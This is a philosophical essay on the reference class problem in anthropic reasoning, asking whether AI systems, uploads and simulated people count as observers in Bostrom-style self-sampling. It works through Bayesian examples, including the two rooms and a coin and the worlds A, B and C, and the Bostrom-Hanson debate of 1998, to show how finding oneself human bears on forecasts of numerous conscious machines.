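# Do AI Systems and Digital Minds Count as Observers Like Us? The Reference Class in Anthropic Reasoning

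## Self-sampling and the reference class

Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions about the world from the fact that one exists as an observer of a certain kind, at a certain place and time. The cosmologist Brandon Carter coined the term "anthropic principle" in 1974 but later regretted it, because "anthropic" refers to humans and the reasoning applies to observers in general. In *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of someone who catches a hundred fish, all longer than six inches. If the net can't hold smaller fish, the catch is no evidence about whether there are any. Our existence filters our evidence in a similar way. Every observer comes from a planet where intelligent life arose, so the fact that it arose on Earth does not show that it arises easily, provided it would have arisen somewhere even if it rarely did.

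That warning only tells you what not to conclude. To get further, you need a rule for what to expect when a world contains many observers in different situations and you might be any of them. Bostrom builds up to one in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*, starting with a case he calls Dungeon. The whole world is a dungeon of one hundred cells with one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. Every prisoner knows this, and you are one of them. Your credence (degree of belief expressed as a probability) that your cell is blue should be 90%.

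Most people accept this at once, but Bostrom also defends it with bets. Suppose a bookmaker trades in tickets that pay a prisoner $1 if his cell is blue. Prisoners with a credence of 95% will pay up to 95 cents for a ticket, and at that price the hundred of them together spend $95 and collect $90. Prisoners with a credence of 85% will sell tickets for 85 cents, and together they take in $85 and pay out $90. Only a credence of 90% protects the group from bets that are certain to lose it money. A rule that assigned bets by name ("if you are Harry Smith, bet red; if you are Geraldine Truman, bet blue", and so on) could win every bet, but the prisoners have no information that would let them pick the right one of the many such rules.

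Bostrom generalises the answer into the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), under which you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the actual observers in your reference class. The reference class is the set of observers of which you should reason as if you were a random member. These definitions are circular, so something else has to fix the boundary of the class. The statistician Radford Neal objects in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) that every form of SSA is poorly defined until someone supplies a basis for doing so. In *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class*, Schneider and Olum (2013) define an observer as any conscious agent, and the class as all observers so alike that we could be, or could have been, any of them. This helps a little, but most of the difficulty now lies in deciding what "could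 have been" means.

Reasoning as if you were randomly sampled does not require that any sampling took place. Bostrom's prisoners may have been in the same cells since the beginning of the universe, and the answer is still 90%, provided they know nothing that bears on the colour. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) makes the same point with a game show in which a prize sits behind one of three doors. You can give each door a probability of 1/3 without believing that anyone placed the prize at random.

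In Dungeon, everyone lives at the same time and, as far as the story goes, is much alike. Two cases by the philosopher John Leslie, which Bostrom adopts, widen the reference class. In the first, experimenters give emeralds to three people in one century and to five thousand people several centuries later. If you hold an emerald and do not know which century you are in, you should bet on the later one, since five thousand people win that bet and three lose it. The class can therefore include people from different centuries. In the second, someone rears three humans of one sex and, many centuries later, five thousand of the other. You learn that you are one of these people and that you are female. Leslie thinks you should conclude that the large batch was almost certainly female, and he rejects the reply that your genes are female, so you would have been female in any case. If he is right,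 men and women share a class, and lacking a trait that you have had since conception does not by itself exclude someone from your class.

### Two rooms and a coin

None of these cases shows where the reference class stops. For that, Bostrom uses a simpler set-up, which requires the odds form of Bayes' rule. The odds of hypothesis H against hypothesis K are your credence in H divided by your credence in K. When you learn evidence E, you multiply those odds by the probability of E if H is true divided by the probability of E if K is true.

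P(H | E) / P(K | E) = [P(H) / P(K)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | K)]

The odds on the left are the posterior odds, the first ratio on the right is the prior odds, and each probability of E is a likelihood. If you start at even odds and E is three times as probable on H as on K, you end at 3 to 1, which is a credence of 3/4 in H. Under SSA, the likelihood of your evidence on a given hypothesis is the fraction of your reference class that has that evidence if the hypothesis is true.

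Now the set-up. In an otherwise empty world an automatic machine tosses a fair coin. Whichever way the coin lands, the machine creates a man in Room 1. If it lands heads, and only then, the machine also puts something, x, in Room 2. You find yourself in one of the rooms and then learn that it is Room 1. What should your credence in heads be? (The online text of Bostrom's chapter swaps heads and tails in a few lines of its working, so it is worth fixing the convention: heads always means that Room 2 has something in it.)

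Suppose x is another man. If the coin lands tails, the reference class has one member, who is in Room 1, so the likelihood of being in Room 1 is 1. If it lands heads, the class has two members, one of them in Room 1, so the likelihood is 1/2. You began at even odds, so your odds of heads to tails are now 1 to 2, which is a credence of 1/3 in heads.

One objection to giving heads a credence of 1/3 is that the coin is fair and you have learned nothing about it. Bostrom replies that if you had instead learned that you were in Room 2, you would have been certain of heads. Since one of the two possible answers would raise your credence in heads, the other must lower it for your beliefs to be consistent. The effect grows with the number of extra men. If heads filled ninety-nine further rooms, the likelihood of being in Room 1 given heads would be 1/100, and your credence in heads would fall to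 1/101.

If x is a rock instead, it observes nothing, so you could not have found yourself in its place, and the reference class excludes it. The class then has one member whether the coin landed heads or tails, so the likelihood is 1 either way and your credence in heads stays at 1/2.

So the man in Room 1 has to know what kind of thing x would be before he can assign a probability to heads, even though he knows he is not x.

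In Bostrom's Dungeon thought experiment, ninety of the hundred cells are blue. Suppose ten of the blue cells hold polar bears. If the reference class excludes bears, it has ninety members, eighty of them in blue cells, so your credence that you are in a blue cell is 80/90. If it includes bears, you start at 90/100, notice that you are not a bear, rule out ten blue cells, and arrive at 80/90 again. The status of the bears makes no difference because there are ten of them on every hypothesis. Membership begins to matter when the competing hypotheses disagree about how many members, or would-be members, there are.

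Brewer and colleagues think that even there the problem is mostly illusory. Their version of SSA concerns proportions, such as the share of a population that is Welsh. Enlarging the class from Britain to the world only multiplies one unknown proportion by another, and what you learn about the Welsh share of Britain stays the same. But they require the class to include the whole population the question is about, since a smaller class gives wrong answers. Under this condition, a class of humans alone is too small for estimating what share of all minds will be digital. Their result therefore restricts the choice of class in the case of digital minds, and anyone with an independent reason to exclude machines will not accept the condition.

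### Observer-moments and the Self-Indication Assumption

Bostrom treats the answer of 1/3 as provisional. In a later chapter, *Observation Selection Theory*, he divides observers into observer-moments, brief time-segments of an observer. Under his Strong Self-Sampling Assumption (SSSA), you should reason as if your present observer-moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class. His example is Mr. Amnesiac, the only observer who ever exists, who spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2 and cannot remember where he has been. SSA doesn't help him work out which room he is in, because there is only one observer to sample. Under SSSA, he should at every moment give Room 1 a credence of 2/3, since two thirds of his observer-moments are there. The length of a moment does not matter so long as all moments have the same length.

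The change weakens the argument for 1/3. A man who has just learned that he is in Room 1 knows something he didn't know before, so his present observer-moment may have a different reference class from his earlier one. If it does, he can keep his credence in heads at 1/2. Bostrom claims only that this is permissible, so someone who prefers the universal reference class, which contains every observer-moment, may still answer 1/3. The minimal reference class is the opposite extreme and contains only the observer-moments that are subjectively indistinguishable from one's own.

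The Self-Indication Assumption, or SIA, holds that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. In the two-room case with two men, SIA sets the odds at 2 to 1 in favour of heads before you know your room, because heads makes two observers and tails makes one. Learning that you are in Room 1 then halves the odds, as before, giving even odds and a credence of 1/2. With a rock in Room 2, there is one observer either way, so SIA changes nothing and the answer is again 1/2. Neal shows that the size of the reference class cancels in general, provided that the class contains everyone who could have your evidence, because SIA multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the number of members in the class and SSA divides it by the same number.

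Bostrom rejects SIA because it implies that your existence alone is a reason to favour a theory with a vast population over one with a sparse population. Anyone who agrees with him and keeps SSA must say who is in the reference class, because without SIA the effect of that choice does not cancel out.

### When x is an AI

Suppose the occupant of Room 2 would be an AI system. The man in Room 1 knows that the coin was fair, that he is a man, and which room he is in. Under SSA, his credence in heads should be 1/3 if the AI would belong to his reference class and 1/2 if it would not. Examining the coin or Room 1 would not help him decide whether it would belong, and the AI may not exist.

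Neal finds it unacceptable for the choice of reference class to change anyone's beliefs about the world, because, he argues, the choice is not itself a belief about the world. As Neal reports it, Bostrom's position is that choosing a class is like choosing a prior, and reasonable people may differ without anyone being mistaken. Such differences would be easier to accept if the candidates for membership were all remote cases with no bearing on current questions.

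Bostrom did leave the boundary open. Having ruled out rocks, armchairs, planets, books, plants and bacteria, he lists four ways in which a being could be a borderline case:

- intellectual limitations, as with chimpanzees, Neanderthals, people with brain damage, and people who cannot follow the reasoning that SSA involves;
- insufficient information, as with people who do not know about the experiment;
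- the lack of some passing thought, as with people who could apply SSA to their situation but happen not to think of it;
- exotic mentality, for which his examples are angels, "superintelligent computers" and "posthumans", that is, successors of present-day humans with greatly altered capacities.

He does not claim that a being leaves the class by going far enough in any of these directions, and he remarks that perhaps no intellect is too smart to belong. He also thinks the details may not matter for many purposes, since a thought experiment can stipulate that there are no borderline cases and most real applications come close to having none.

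This reassurance is weaker for digital minds. It works well for Neanderthals because their numbers are much the same on every hypothesis anyone is likely to compare. But the number of digital minds that will ever exist could be anything from zero to more than all the humans who have lived, and hypotheses about the long future are largely hypotheses about that number. Digital minds are therefore like x in Room 2, where membership in the reference class changes the answer, and unlike the polar bears.

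*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad 2025) reports a survey of 67 researchers and forecasters from early 2025. Their median estimates were a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle and a 65% probability that someone will have created one by 2100. The median respondent also thought that, within five years of the first one, digital minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who already take the subject seriously, so the figures are better evidence that informed people consider large numbers of digital minds possible than of how likely such numbers are.

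They define a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. This is too narrow for questions about the reference class, because consciousness is one of the proposed tests of membership. For anyone who adopts that test, the definition would settle in advance whether digital minds belong. A broader definition, on which a digital mind is a mind, or a candidate for being one, that runs on a computer, leaves the question open. The term then covers beings that differ a good deal from one another.

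An AI system is a program that people build or train, usually to do some kind of work, without copying any particular person's brain. Its inner workings may be very different from a human's, and it may well know that it is an AI.

An upload is a computer emulation of a particular person's brain. In a footnote to *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom sketches how one might be made. Researchers would catalogue what each type of neuron does, scan one brain in enough detail to map its network, run the network on a powerful computer and connect it to artificial senses and limbs. If running the right computation is enough to produce a mind, the upload would have the original person's memories and desires. An upload of someone alive today would remember a human childhood and, unless deceived, would know that it now ran on a machine.

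A simulated person is a digital mind whose experience is like that of a biological human and who does not know that it is simulated. It could be an upload that woke in simulated surroundings and took them for the ordinary world, or a person whom the simulation produced from the start, with no biological original. The man in Room 1 knows that he is not the AI next door, but a biological human whose experience matches that of a simulated person cannot know that he is not simulated. Schneider and Olum hold that any reference class must include at least the observers whom you cannot distinguish from yourself, and they assume that these include computer simulations. Someone could accept that and still exclude every AI system that knows it is an AI.

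### Worlds A, B and C

The possible answers may treat AI systems and simulated people differently, so the example with one coin and two rooms is not quite enough to compare those answers. Three imaginary worlds are enough. They share the same entire human history and differ only in what else they contain.

| World | Biological humans, past and future | Digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 billion | none |
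| B | 100 billion | 100 trillion, all of whom know that they are digital |
| C | 100 billion | 100 trillion simulated people, none of whom know that they are simulated |

The total of 100 billion humans is a realistic size. A person's birth rank is their position in the order of births within a class. Among humans, Brewer and colleagues put the rank of people alive today at about 50 billion, while Neal uses 60 billion. A total of 100 billion therefore places the present somewhere near the middle of human history. The figure of 100 trillion digital minds has no such support and is not a forecast. It makes digital minds outnumber humans by a thousand to one, which is enough to show clearly how including them in the reference class changes the results.

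The prior credence in each world is 1/3. This is your credence before you take into account that you exist or which observer you are, so it does not yet include the extra weight that SIA gives to worlds with larger populations. Nobody has evidence that the three worlds are equally likely, but the assumption matters little because the odds form of Bayes' rule lets readers substitute their own priors. For example, a reader who initially thinks world A is ten times as likely as world B can multiply the same likelihood ratio by ten.

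## The argument from finding oneself human

Set world C aside for now and suppose that the actual world is either A, with humans alone, or B, with a thousand digital minds for every human. You know that you are human. If you accept SSA and count those digital minds in your reference class, this everyday fact becomes strong evidence that you live in A. The argument has four premises:

1. You should reason as if you were a random sample from all the actual observers in your reference class. (This is SSA.)
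2. If people build large numbers of digital minds, those minds will be observers.
3. Those observers will belong to your reference class, along with every past and future human.
4. You are a biological human, and you know it.

On this argument, finding yourself human should lower your credence in any future in which digital minds greatly outnumber humans. The physicist Raphael Bousso drew this conclusion in his answer to Edge's 2015 question about thinking machines, calling it extremely unlikely that a much larger civilisation of machines will supplant us. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) starts from similar premises but leaves out the fact that we are human, and concludes that a randomly chosen observer may well be artificial if machine intelligences commonly outlast their makers.

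### The size of the shift

Let n be the number of humans who ever live and m the number of digital minds. The class has n + m members and n of them are human, so under SSA

P(human | n humans, m digital minds) = n / (n + m)

In world A, m is zero and the probability is 1. In world B it is 100 billion divided by 100.1 trillion, or 1/1,001. The odds form of Bayes' rule then gives

P(B | human) / P(A | human) = [P(B) / P(A)] × 1/1,001

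If you began with even odds, they are now 1 to 1,001 against B, which is a credence of 1/1,002, or about 0.1%.

You know much more about yourself than that you are human, but the extra detail makes no difference. The probability of being exactly the person you are is one in 100 billion in A and one in 100.1 trillion in B, so the probability in B is again 1/1,001 of that in A. Your birth rank among humans doesn't change this ratio either, because both worlds have the same human history.

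Considering only two hypotheses is crude, because humans could make up any share of all observers. For any given share, the likelihood of being human equals that share. Brewer and colleagues call being a conscious human "weak evidence" that humans are a large proportion of conscious beings, and for moderate proportions they are right. If you start by treating every share between 0 and 1 as equally probable, learning that you are human raises your credence that humans are the majority only from 1/2 to 3/4. But that prior gives just one chance in a thousand to shares below one in a thousand, so it nearly rules out worlds like B in advance. If you instead spread your prior evenly over orders of magnitude, from one in a million up to one, your credence in shares below one in a thousand starts at 1/2 and falls to about 0.1% once you take into account that you are human.

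Brewer and colleagues also point out that solipsism, on which you are the only conscious being, has the highest likelihood of any hypothesis. Hardly anyone believes it, because almost everyone gives it a tiny prior probability. How much you should believe A or B likewise depends on the prior probability you gave it.

| Credence in B before | Credence in B after |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.9% |
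| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 50% |
| 99.99% | 91% |

To end up thinking B more likely than not, you need prior odds of more than 1,001 to 1 in its favour. Few forecasts about technology justify that much confidence. The median respondent in Caviola and Saad's survey put the probability that digital minds are possible in principle at 90%. Someone who took 90% as the upper limit for their prior probability of B would end up with a probability below 1%.

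### What follows from it

It is easy to overstate the result. If you accept the calculation and did not start out nearly certain of B, you should think it probable that at least one of these is true:

- digital minds will never greatly outnumber humans;
- people will build vast numbers of thinking machines, but the machines will not be observers;
- digital minds will be observers, but they fall outside your reference class;
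- SSA is the wrong rule.

The argument is still compatible with a fair number of digital minds. If there were as many of them as humans, a prior of 1/2 would fall only to 1/3. If they outnumbered us ten to one, it would fall to 1/12, or about 8%. The argument becomes strong when they outnumber us by hundreds or thousands to one.

Being human counts against a future full of machines only if those machines are observers. Suppose you give a credence of 10% to a future without machines, 45% to a future with 100 trillion machines that are observers, and 45% to a future with the same number of machines that are not. The probability of finding yourself human is 1, 1/1,001 and 1 on these hypotheses, respectively. After updating, you should have a credence of 18% in no machines, less than 0.1% in machines that are observers, and 82% in machines that are not, so you should still expect a future with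 machines. People who already doubt that an AI system could be conscious will find it most natural to give up premise 2.

### The exchange of August 1998

Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson argued about premise 3 in August 1998 on the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped that technology would carry people beyond their biological limits. The discussion concerned John Leslie's *The End of the World*, which defends the doomsday argument, according to which our early place in human history is evidence that the total number of people will not be enormously larger than the number so far. A subscriber called Mark suggested a way to avoid this conclusion. If most future minds turn out to be copies of uploaded humans, people alive today could still be about halfway through the organic human race, and the many later minds would not make their position odd. Bostrom (1998) replied in *Re: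 Leslie's "The End of the World"* by asking what was so relevant about being organic.

Hanson then raised the case in which all intelligence is either "bio" or "postbio", with postbios living for thousands to billions of years. Bostrom answered on 13 August that if both kinds belong to one reference class, as tall and short people do, then finding yourself bio would indicate that postbios don't vastly outnumber bios. He called the question of whether they do belong to one class a deep problem, and suspected, without being certain, that there might be a loophole if postbios are fundamentally different from us. He added that someone with very strong evidence against an early end for humanity may remain fairly confident that it won't happen, even after hearing the argument. But he said that people who know little should have priors nearer to fifty-fifty, and that the argument shifts those priors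 just as far as fifty-fifty priors based on a great deal of information.

The next day Hanson objected to the shared class. He quoted a passage in which Leslie imagines a complaint against a class that starts with the split from the Neanderthals, on the grounds that this is too much like a man counting only people born no earlier than himself. Bostrom replied that this complaint is about making the class too narrow by leaving out earlier beings, while Hanson was objecting to a class that was too wide. Hanson then clarified that if you are strict about which early beings to count and generous about later ones, you will be earlier in the birth order than in an unbiased class, and the total population will look smaller than it should.

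Hanson (1998) objected in *Re: Objection to the Doomsday Argument?* that it was not fair to pick the last big change in intelligence and define "like us" as at least as smart as we are. He thought it would be better to exclude smarter creatures as well as dumber ones. Two days later, though, he suggested "animal", "conscious mind" and "primate" as less biased classes, and a class of conscious minds would include any conscious machine.

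Bostrom did not think an appeal to fairness could settle the matter, and he proposed a test called the amnesia chamber. In this test, you imagine forgetting some fact about yourself and ask what probabilities you would then assign. If you forgot your birthday, you would give March a probability of about 1/12. But you could not forget everything except that you are a material object, because you would no longer be able to assign probabilities. So you may treat yourself as a random sample of people with various birthdays, but not of all material objects. Bostrom doubted that you could forget whether you were a human or a flatworm and still be the same rational being, which counted against Hanson's class of animals. He later described the test as setting a lower bound on the reference class. If you could be ignorant of whether you are a certain kind of being, that kind belongs in the class,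 but failing the test does not show that a kind should be excluded.

In *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument*, Hanson (1998) uses a toy example to show how much the conclusion depends on the choice of reference class. Each combination of four places and five times holds a dead rock, a monkey, a human or a posthuman. Four possible histories are equally probable at the start. In the first, humans never evolve. In the second, a single human lives among seven monkeys and humanity dies out at once. In the third, there are three humans and three monkeys, and then all life ends. The fourth is like the third except that four posthumans follow. You are the human alive at the third time, which rules out the history without humans and fits the other three equally well.

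| Reference class | Humanity dies out at once | Posthumans follow |
|---|---|---|
| humans | 60% | 20% |
| humans and posthumans | 68% | 10% |
| monkeys, humans and posthumans | 32% | 26% |

Hanson gives figures only for early extinction, and he prints 72% where his formula, 1/(1 + 1/3 + 1/7), gives 68%. Adding posthumans to a reference class of humans halves the probability of a posthuman future. Adding monkeys as well raises that probability above its original value, because the history with early extinction then contains many monkeys that you might have been.

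Something similar happens with A and B. Suppose that both worlds also contain 100 trillion animals in your reference class. The probability of being human is then 1/1,001 in A and 1/2,001 in B, so finding yourself human raises the odds against B by a factor of about two instead of a thousand. An even prior on B falls to about 1/3. The shift is small because humans are already rare in the class in A, and the digital minds in B make them only about twice as rare.

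Observers on other planets would dilute the argument in the same way if they exist in both worlds. Bostrom therefore requires, in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, another chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, that anyone using SSA count everyone who belongs in the reference class. He also suggested in the 1998 exchange that our not being posthumans could itself be evidence that there are not many alien posthumans, so dilution by them would also be improbable.

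Hanson preferred to drop the class of minds altogether. He suggested treating "I" as a position that could have been any place and time, rocks included, which leaves the three surviving histories equally probable. Bostrom (1998), in *Re: Doomsday Closing Argument*, found this incoherent. He argued that if the class includes grains of sand, it is astonishing that you turned out to be an observer, and nobody can say whether one member is your body or each of the bacteria inside it. He still could not say whether posthumans belong in the class, and wrote that the question of what to include was perhaps the biggest remaining philosophical problem in anthropic reasoning.

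### Early humans would have been wrong

A Cro-Magnon hunter could have made the same argument. If he had counted city dwellers in his reference class, he could have noticed that he was not one and concluded that there would never be many of them. The original Cro-Magnon objection was about the size of the human species. Bostrom replies to it that a probabilistic method may mislead some of its users without being a bad method. If everyone who ever lives guesses that they are not among the first tenth of humans, 90% will be right.

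Brewer and colleagues defend the inference with an analogy. Only about four people in a million are born in Monaco. Someone born there who started with a flat prior and knew nothing else about the sizes of countries would assign a probability of 3/4 to Monaco having more people than the United States. That conclusion would be false even though the calculation was correct. Any statistical method can go wrong on unusual data, but such data are rare.

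I think this reply works less well for digital minds than for Monaco.

If world B is actual and everyone in the class applies the rule, 99.9% of them get the right answer. But all of those are digital minds, who could have worked out that B is actual by noticing that they are digital. Only the 100 billion humans need the rule, and in B all of them get the wrong answer.

Bets illustrate the problem. Suppose a fair coin decides whether A or B is actual, and a bookmaker sells tickets that pay $1 if A is. A human who follows the argument will pay about 99.9 cents for one. If every human buys one, together they gain about $100 million in A and lose about $99.9 billion in B. In Bostrom's dungeon, betting at the odds SSA implies protected the prisoners as a group. Here it gives humans as a group an even chance of losing about a thousand times what they could gain. A defender of SSA can reply that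 bets are a poor guide to credence when the number of bettors depends on the outcome, but the number of human bettors is the same in both worlds.

### "I could not have been an AI"

Another objection is that you are a human being and could never have been a computer program, so it makes no sense to be surprised that you aren't one. Hanson made a version of this objection in his essay, where he found it hard to make sense of the prior behind the doomsday argument outside a religious picture in which souls wait for God to choose their bodies.

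The standard answer is a thought experiment that Leslie uses to show that a trait you were born with can still be evidence. An experiment creates two batches of humans, three of one sex and five thousand of the other, and you start with even odds on which sex is in the large batch. If you are female, the probability of that is 5,000/5,003 if the large batch is female and 3/5,003 if it is male. The odds therefore become 5,000 to 3, a credence of 99.94% that the large batch is female. If everyone in the experiment bets that the large batch shares their own sex, five thousand win and three lose. The bet is a good one even if nobody could have been born the other sex, and it doesn't assume that souls exist before their bodies.

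Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, makes the point with a gene that has a common and a rare variant. If you know which variant you carry but not which one is common, you should think yours is probably the common one.

So the objection does not rule out all reasoning about traits you could not have lacked. But this does not show that digital minds are in your reference class. Suppose one batch in the experiment consists of humans and the other of AI systems, and you know that you are human. If the AI systems can consider the question and bet on it, the same count of winners and losers is a reason to bet that the large batch was human. If they are machines that never consider anything, they place no bets, and the count includes only humans. Leslie's case therefore carries over only if the AI systems resemble its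 men and women in the respects that matter, which is premise 3.

Another difference is that Leslie's experiment produces 5,003 people whichever sex is in the majority, while A and B differ in how many observers exist. The total does vary in the two-room case, where a coin decides whether a second man exists, but both occupants are men. The argument from being human has to handle both a varying total and different kinds of observers at once.

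### Forecasting from an armchair

Whether anyone will build 100 trillion digital minds seems to depend on chips, electricity, money and law, but the argument leads to an almost conclusive answer without considering any of these. Even if engineers and economists gather evidence that favours B by 100 to 1, someone who began with even odds and accepts all four premises will give B a probability of only 9%.

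The same reasoning gives implausible results even when we know the objective chances. Suppose officials will toss a fair coin tomorrow and build the minds if it lands heads. You should be 99.9% sure of tails before the toss. Or suppose there is a 10% chance of rain tomorrow, and humanity resolves to build the 100 trillion minds unless it rains. You should now be 99% sure of rain. Nobody thinks a resolution about computers can bring rain, so a rule under which the resolution should make you expect rain looks defective.

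Philosophers call this kind of overconfidence the presumptuous philosopher problem. Brewer and colleagues describe it as a problem for SIA, whose users favour heavily populated universes before they have observed any. The coin and rain examples show that SSA has this problem too, since its users are too sure that the population will stay small.

One defence is that strong evidence ought to overturn expert opinion. In *The Doomsday Argument*, another chapter of the same book, Bostrom describes two urns, one with ten numbered balls and the other with a million. A coin toss selects an urn, and someone draws ball number 7 from it. You should be 99.999% sure that the urn has ten balls, and no one would call that presumptuous. But someone really did draw the ball, and people dispute whether being human is enough like drawing a ball. Bostrom himself finds significant differences between humanity's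 actual situation and the thought experiments that support SSA, and calls the attempt to treat them as alike inconclusive.

Hanson (1998) argues more modestly in *Doomsday Closing Argument* that when a forecast implies we occupy a special position, we have reason to look for weak points in it, since people like to think they are special. But he thinks the implication gives us little reason to revise the forecast itself, because we are special in some respects and this could be one of them.

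The extreme figures also assume complete confidence in the premises. Suppose you are 90% confident that both SSA is right and digital minds belong in your class, and would give B 50% if either premise were false. Averaging the two answers, weighted by your confidence in each case, gives B about 5%. If you are only 50% confident in the premises, the average is about 25%. Once the number of digital minds is large enough, increasing it further hardly changes the result, because nearly all your remaining credence in B comes from your doubts about the argument.

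Adopting SIA would exactly cancel the shift, but it would also lead us to a different conclusion about the world without any observation. Bostrom objected to Hanson in 1998 that if an infinite universe is possible at all, SIA makes it certain that the universe is infinite, and he implied that physicists would not accept this. Bostrom still thinks the doomsday argument fails. Since he keeps SSA and rejects SIA, he has to look for the fault in the choice of reference class.

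## Consciousness as the test of membership

One natural option is for the reference class to include all conscious beings and nothing else. A being is conscious in this sense if it has subjective experience. Standish (2008), in *Ants are not Conscious*, holds that the class must consist of conscious entities. He allows that someone might narrow it further, for instance to beings capable of introspection, but he uses the widest version, which includes all conscious observers.

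The test handles most of Bostrom's borderline cases. People who can't follow the reasoning behind SSA, have never heard of the experiment, or aren't thinking about it still have experiences, so they belong. Chimpanzees and superintelligent computers belong if they are conscious. The criterion is clear, though we may not know whether a given computer meets it.

The main appeal of this test is that the question "which observer am I?" seems to presuppose experience. Under SSA, you consider the observers you might have been, and you could only have been something with a point of view. You could not have been a rock, and if an AI system has no experience, you could not have been that system either, however well it talks.

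The physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki objected that nothing selected us at random from a class of observers, so we should not calculate as though something had. Page (2007), in *Typicality Defended*, replies with the example of a universe that is certain to contain one region whose observer sees result 1 and 999 regions whose observers see result 2. Described from outside, both results exist with probability 1, so finding result 1 tells you nothing. But each observer sees only one result, so the first-person probabilities must add up to 1, with 0.001 for result 1 and 0.999 for result 2. Page takes conscious perceptions as the basic units and puts all of them in the reference class.

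His reply defends self-sampling well, but it gives less support to the consciousness test. By his own account, the argument works equally well if the units are complete physical descriptions of planets or the pooled records of a scientific community. He prefers conscious perceptions because they seem to him the most fundamental. According to *Antropocentric Bias*, however, either observers are metaphysically special or there is no reason to privilege one physical pattern over another. A supporter of the consciousness test therefore has to accept that observers are metaphysically special, which people who think of consciousness as one more kind of information processing may not want to do.

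### From being human to machines without experience

Under this test, the simulated people in World C are members of the class if such people are possible at all, because they have experiences by definition. World B divides into two cases, because its 100 trillion AI systems may or may not be conscious, and they join the class only if they are.

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that the future will contain that many AI systems and, if it does, a 50% chance that they will be conscious. You then take into account that you are human.

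| Future | Credence before | Probability of being human | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| no AI systems | 50% | 1 | 66.6% |
| 100 trillion, not conscious | 25% | 1 | 33.3% |
| 100 trillion, conscious | 25% | 1/1,001 | 0.03% |

Your credence that there will be many AI systems has fallen from 50% to about 33%, and your credence that they will be conscious if there are many has fallen from 50% to about 0.1%. The argument from being human therefore implies that if AI systems ever vastly outnumber us, they will almost certainly not be conscious. Pereira applies a similar argument to whether superintelligent AI will exist, rather than whether it will be conscious.

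Finding that you are human is evidence mainly against the claim that machines will be both numerous and conscious, because only that combination makes it improbable that you are human. If the future is full of unconscious machines, you are as likely to be human as if there were no machines. If there are only a few conscious machines, you are almost as likely to be human. The evidence therefore doesn't lower the probability of many machines, or of conscious ones, by much unless you assume the other.

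A lamp lights only if its bulb works and its switch is on. When you see it dark, you become somewhat less confident that the bulb works and that the switch is on. If you then learn that the switch is on, you conclude that the bulb is dead, even though turning on the switch didn't break it. Similarly, once you have taken into account that you are human, each new reason to expect 100 trillion AI systems is a reason to think that they won't be conscious.

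How the loss divides depends on your starting credences. Someone who is 90% sure that such systems would be conscious, and 50% sure that there will be many of them, ends up 9% sure that there will be many. Someone who starts out 90% sure that there will be many, and only 10% sure that they would be conscious, ends up 89% sure that there will be many. People who find machine consciousness plausible will therefore read the argument as a forecast that few such systems will exist, while people who don't will read it as confirming their doubts about machine consciousness.

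### Ants, Australians and chickens

Standish had already applied this argument to animals. There are far more ants than people, so if ants were conscious, you should expect to be an ant. He recognizes that the same reasoning seems to lead to the absurd conclusion that the Chinese are not conscious, since he lives in Australia and China has about fifty times as many people.

The odds form of Bayes' rule resolves this difficulty. About a fifth of humanity is Chinese. If none of them were conscious, a random conscious human would be only 1.25 times as likely to be Australian, and that factor is far too small to outweigh our evidence that Chinese people are conscious. The factor against 100 trillion machines being conscious is 1,001, and we know much less about the machines.

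Standish himself replaces the question about groups with one about body mass, which he can measure without deciding how to classify anything. From ecological data he estimates that the number of animals of mass m is proportional to m^(−3/2), so nearly all animals are tiny. If every animal down to a microgram is conscious, the probability that a random conscious animal weighs more than 10 kg is

P(mass > 10 kg) = (10 kg / 1 µg)^(−1/2) = 10^(−5)

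He concludes with 99.7% confidence that not all animals are conscious. If he counts only animals the size of ants or larger, his confidence is 99%. For mammals alone it drops to about 90%, which he regards as too weak to rule anything out.

Animals weaken the argument about AI, because the consciousness test admits every animal that has experiences. As in the comparison of A and B, 100 trillion such animals in every future would dilute the update. If there are many AI systems, your credence that they are conscious would fall only from 50% to 33%. Insects alone number far more than 100 trillion, and if they are conscious, the update nearly disappears.

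The conclusion that a vast population of AI systems would lack experience needs the further premise that most animals lack it too. Standish's argument could supply that premise, but it would mean inferring from the fact that you are human that nearly all animals, and machines nobody has built yet, lack experience. Standish also offers a milder reading, on which his result concerns who belongs in the reference class and not who is conscious. On that reading, ants may well have experiences, but it is a mistake to reason as if you might have been an ant. The same reading could apply to AI systems, but adopting it means giving up consciousness as the test of membership.

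### Should your species settle it?

Suppose a company has written a program and you think there is a 50% chance that it is conscious when it runs. If the company will only ever run 100 million copies, the fact that you are human should leave your estimate at about 50%, since the copies would add only a thousandth to the reference class. If it will run 100 trillion copies of the same program, your estimate should drop to 0.1%.

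A defender can correctly reply that the number of copies can be evidence about whether the program is conscious without affecting it, just as the lamp's switch can be evidence about its bulb. But everyone agrees that a lit lamp and a dark lamp are different states of the room. Humans who notice that they are human exist whether or not the copies are conscious, so there is no difference to observe from outside. The evidence is entirely first-personal, and the argument works only if such evidence counts, as Page holds. Rejecting first-personal evidence altogether also creates a problem. Page points out that if all that matters is whether our data exist somewhere, then every theory of a large enough universe fits them equally well, and much of cosmology stops being an observational science.

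Suppose astronomers discover that trillions of self-replicating probes have spread through the galaxy over millions of years, and philosophers can't agree on whether the probes are conscious. The discovery would reasonably change our expectations about our own future, since it shows what technological species can do and leave behind. It is much less clear that the dispute about the probes' consciousness should change those expectations too.

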